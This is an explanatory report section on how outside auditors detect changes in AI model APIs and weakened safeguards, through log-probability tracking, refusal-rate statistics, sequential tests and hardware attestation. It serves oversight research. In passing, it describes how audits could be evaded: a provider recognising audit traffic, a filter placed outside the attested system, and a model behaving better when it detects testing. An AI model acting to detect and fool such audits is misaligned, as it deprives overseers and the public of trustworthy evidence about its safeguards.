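An auditor without access to a model's weights can still check for changes by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single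 step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two didn't reply. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

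A newer method needs only the text of a model's replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model scores two possible first words almost equally. With randomness at its minimum, a model normally starts its reply to a prompt with the same word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They sent such prompts to 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public changelog in which the provider Together AI said it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

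These tests are good at detecting changes, but the changes they detect may have no effect on safety. An auditor who wants to know about safeguards has to measure them directly.

### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose an auditor has a set of harmful requests and records how many the model refuses. The number of prompts she needs at each date is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

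Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates at the two dates. The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 95% to 90%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430.

She would typically see about 409 refusals at the first date and 387 at the second. The number she needs depends heavily on the size of the fall.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Prompts needed at each date |
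|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 70 |
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 95% | 94% | 8,100 |
| 99% | 98% | 2,300 |

The last row matters most for a model with strong safeguards. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of harmful requests that get through, but a test with 430 prompts would usually miss it.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If the auditor uses the same prompts on both dates and compares the two answers to each prompt, she may need far fewer prompts. For example, if 6% of prompts switch from refusal to an answer and 1% switch the other way, about 220 prompts are enough.

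Small tests can miss large changes even with this advantage. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked two small open models 35 harmful questions from a standard benchmark, twice each. He calculated that the smallest change the test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. A result of "no change" from a test that size therefore does not rule out a serious weakening.

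The refusal rate can also mislead on its own. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer default refusals in newer GPT and Claude versions than in earlier ones, and warns that refusals and harmfulness have to be interpreted together. A model that used to refuse an innocent chemistry question and now answers it safely hasn't lost a safeguard. The auditor should therefore also score how much harm each answer could do.

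A model's refusal rate can stay at 95% while the model starts answering some dangerous requests and refusing others it used to answer. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changed, such as from refused to answered. If 3% of requests change from refused to answered and another 3% change from answered to refused, the refusal rate stays the same but this measure is 6%, and the auditor knows which requests to examine.

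### Randomness, settings and repeated tests

The simplest check on randomness is to run the whole test twice on the same day. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, using questions about whether a model would take resources or power it didn't need. Two of the 40 comparisons showed a false difference, as expected at the 5% significance level. Most of the noise came from variability in the models' answers, and the AI that scored them contributed only 2–16%. An auditor with extra money should therefore spend it on more prompts before a better scorer.

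Repeating a prompt provides less information about how a model responds to harmful requests in general than trying a new one. If a tester submits 43 prompts ten times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 430 answers provide about as much information as single answers to 78 different prompts.

An auditor also has to record the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, he found no difference on the questions about resources and power. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. If a provider shortened the model's default reasoning to save money, behaviour could get worse without any change to the weights, and an auditor who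 tested only with long reasoning might not notice.

Frequent testing creates another problem. If she tests every week at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, her chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

One correction is to divide the 5% by 52, so that each test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The yearly rate then stays below 5%, but she needs about 940 prompts at each date to detect the same fall.

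*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) offers a more flexible solution based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, with each new batch of prompts, bets that the current model's scores will differ from the original's. She raises the alarm if her total ever reaches $20. If nothing has changed, she can't expect to make money, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often she checks. She can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count.

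They tested the method on models whose safety training they had removed through fine-tuning, and scored how toxic the answers were. It detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. The method is meant partly for a regulator that has certified a model and can afterwards reach it only through the provider's interface. The regulator would need to save many answers at the start, because it may not be able to query the original model later.

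### Why a weaker safeguard doesn't prove a relaxed condition

Queries can support three findings of increasing difficulty, and an auditor should report them separately.

| Finding | Evidence needed | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its surrounding software changed | A two-sample alarm that recurs when the auditor repeats the test | New weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings or chips |
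| A safeguard weakened | More harmful answers to comparable requests, under the same settings | A deliberate decision, an accident or a switch to another safeguard |
| The developer relaxed a deployment condition | The condition at both dates, and the decision that changed or reinterpreted it | |

Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that a provider could in principle produce a different model's answers by adjusting the next-token probabilities and leaving the weights alone. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether the provider changed the model's weights or only adjusted its probabilities.

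A safeguard may weaken by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees or a bad update. Bugs at Anthropic the same year made Claude's answers worse for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. A test could have detected such changes, but according to the companies, nobody had decided to lower a standard. A bug that took a safeguard below the required level would still be evidence of a breach.

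A weaker safeguard may also still meet the old condition. If a developer's framework requires a model to refuse 85% of a set of harmful requests, a fall from 95% to 90% is allowed without any change to the rule. The developer might also have replaced some refusals with closer monitoring of accounts, which the auditor can't see. If the framework requires only that safeguards be "sufficient", a refusal rate can't show whether the developer complied, and people may disagree about whether a safeguard was required at all, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

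A developer can also change a threshold without changing the model's behavior. Suppose it secretly lowers its pass mark from 95% to 85% while its current model still refuses 96%. The model's answers don't change, so querying it can't reveal the lower pass mark. The change would start to matter with the next model, and outsiders would then face the same uncertainty as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

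A published pass mark would help a good deal. But if the pass mark were 90% and an auditor measured 90% on 430 prompts, her result would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and her prompts might be harder or easier than the developer's. She would need many more prompts, preferably from the same source as the developer's, to conclude that the model had failed.

### What queries can't reach

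Outsiders can test only the version of a model that the provider offers them, not one that the developer uses internally. The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex would have applied to internal use. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act covers such use, with narrow exceptions, but that a method for applying its duties when an internal model answers requests has yet to be developed.

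A tester who can only use the public version of a model can't test what selected partners receive. If a developer removed a safeguard for 20 approved companies, the public version would give the same answers as before. One of those companies could test the model's refusals itself, but its contract might forbid it to publish the result, and it may be happy with the arrangement.

Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that recognized an audit could answer it with the advertised model and serve other customers something else. Sending prompts that resemble ordinary use from several ordinary accounts makes an audit harder to recognize. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Kaplan found no less drift on his most test-like questions than on the others, but he couldn't rule out this problem.

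Providers also control the terms of access. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring more expensive there. There is no evidence that OpenAI made the change for this purpose.

For these reasons, a pass is weaker evidence than an alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the two-sample test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the real model.

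### Signed proof of which model is running

Attestation could show whether the model changed without any statistics. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed message includes a fresh random number so that the provider can't reuse an old message.

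The hash has to cover the model as well as the program that runs it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment in which the attested software contains the expected hashes of the model's files and checks the files against them before loading the model. The provider doesn't have to reveal the weights, so attestation could work for closed models.

If a developer publishes the hash of a model and its safeguards at release, a customer's software could check the signed hash at the start of every session. If the hash changed, customers would know at their next session that something was different, and an auditor could run a refusal test to see whether the change affected what the model refuses. But if a harmful-request filter ran on a separate machine outside the attested system, the developer could switch it off without changing the hash. The attested system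 therefore needs to include the filter, along with any hidden instructions and settings.

The overhead seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) suggests hashing the weights only once, at startup, and using one signature for each batch of answers.

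Adoption is the larger obstacle. Ansari rates attestation of running models as "near-term", which on his scale means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up. The main vendors' interfaces don't offer attestation to customers. Ansari also found that none of the 20 mechanisms he assessed would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. As with hardware-signed records of training, whoever owns the building that houses the chip has plenty of time to attack it.

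Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is safe or meets the developer's conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof chips that would run a model only with particular safeguards in place. Somebody could still loosen the chips' rules, so outsiders would need to see every version of them as well as the signatures.
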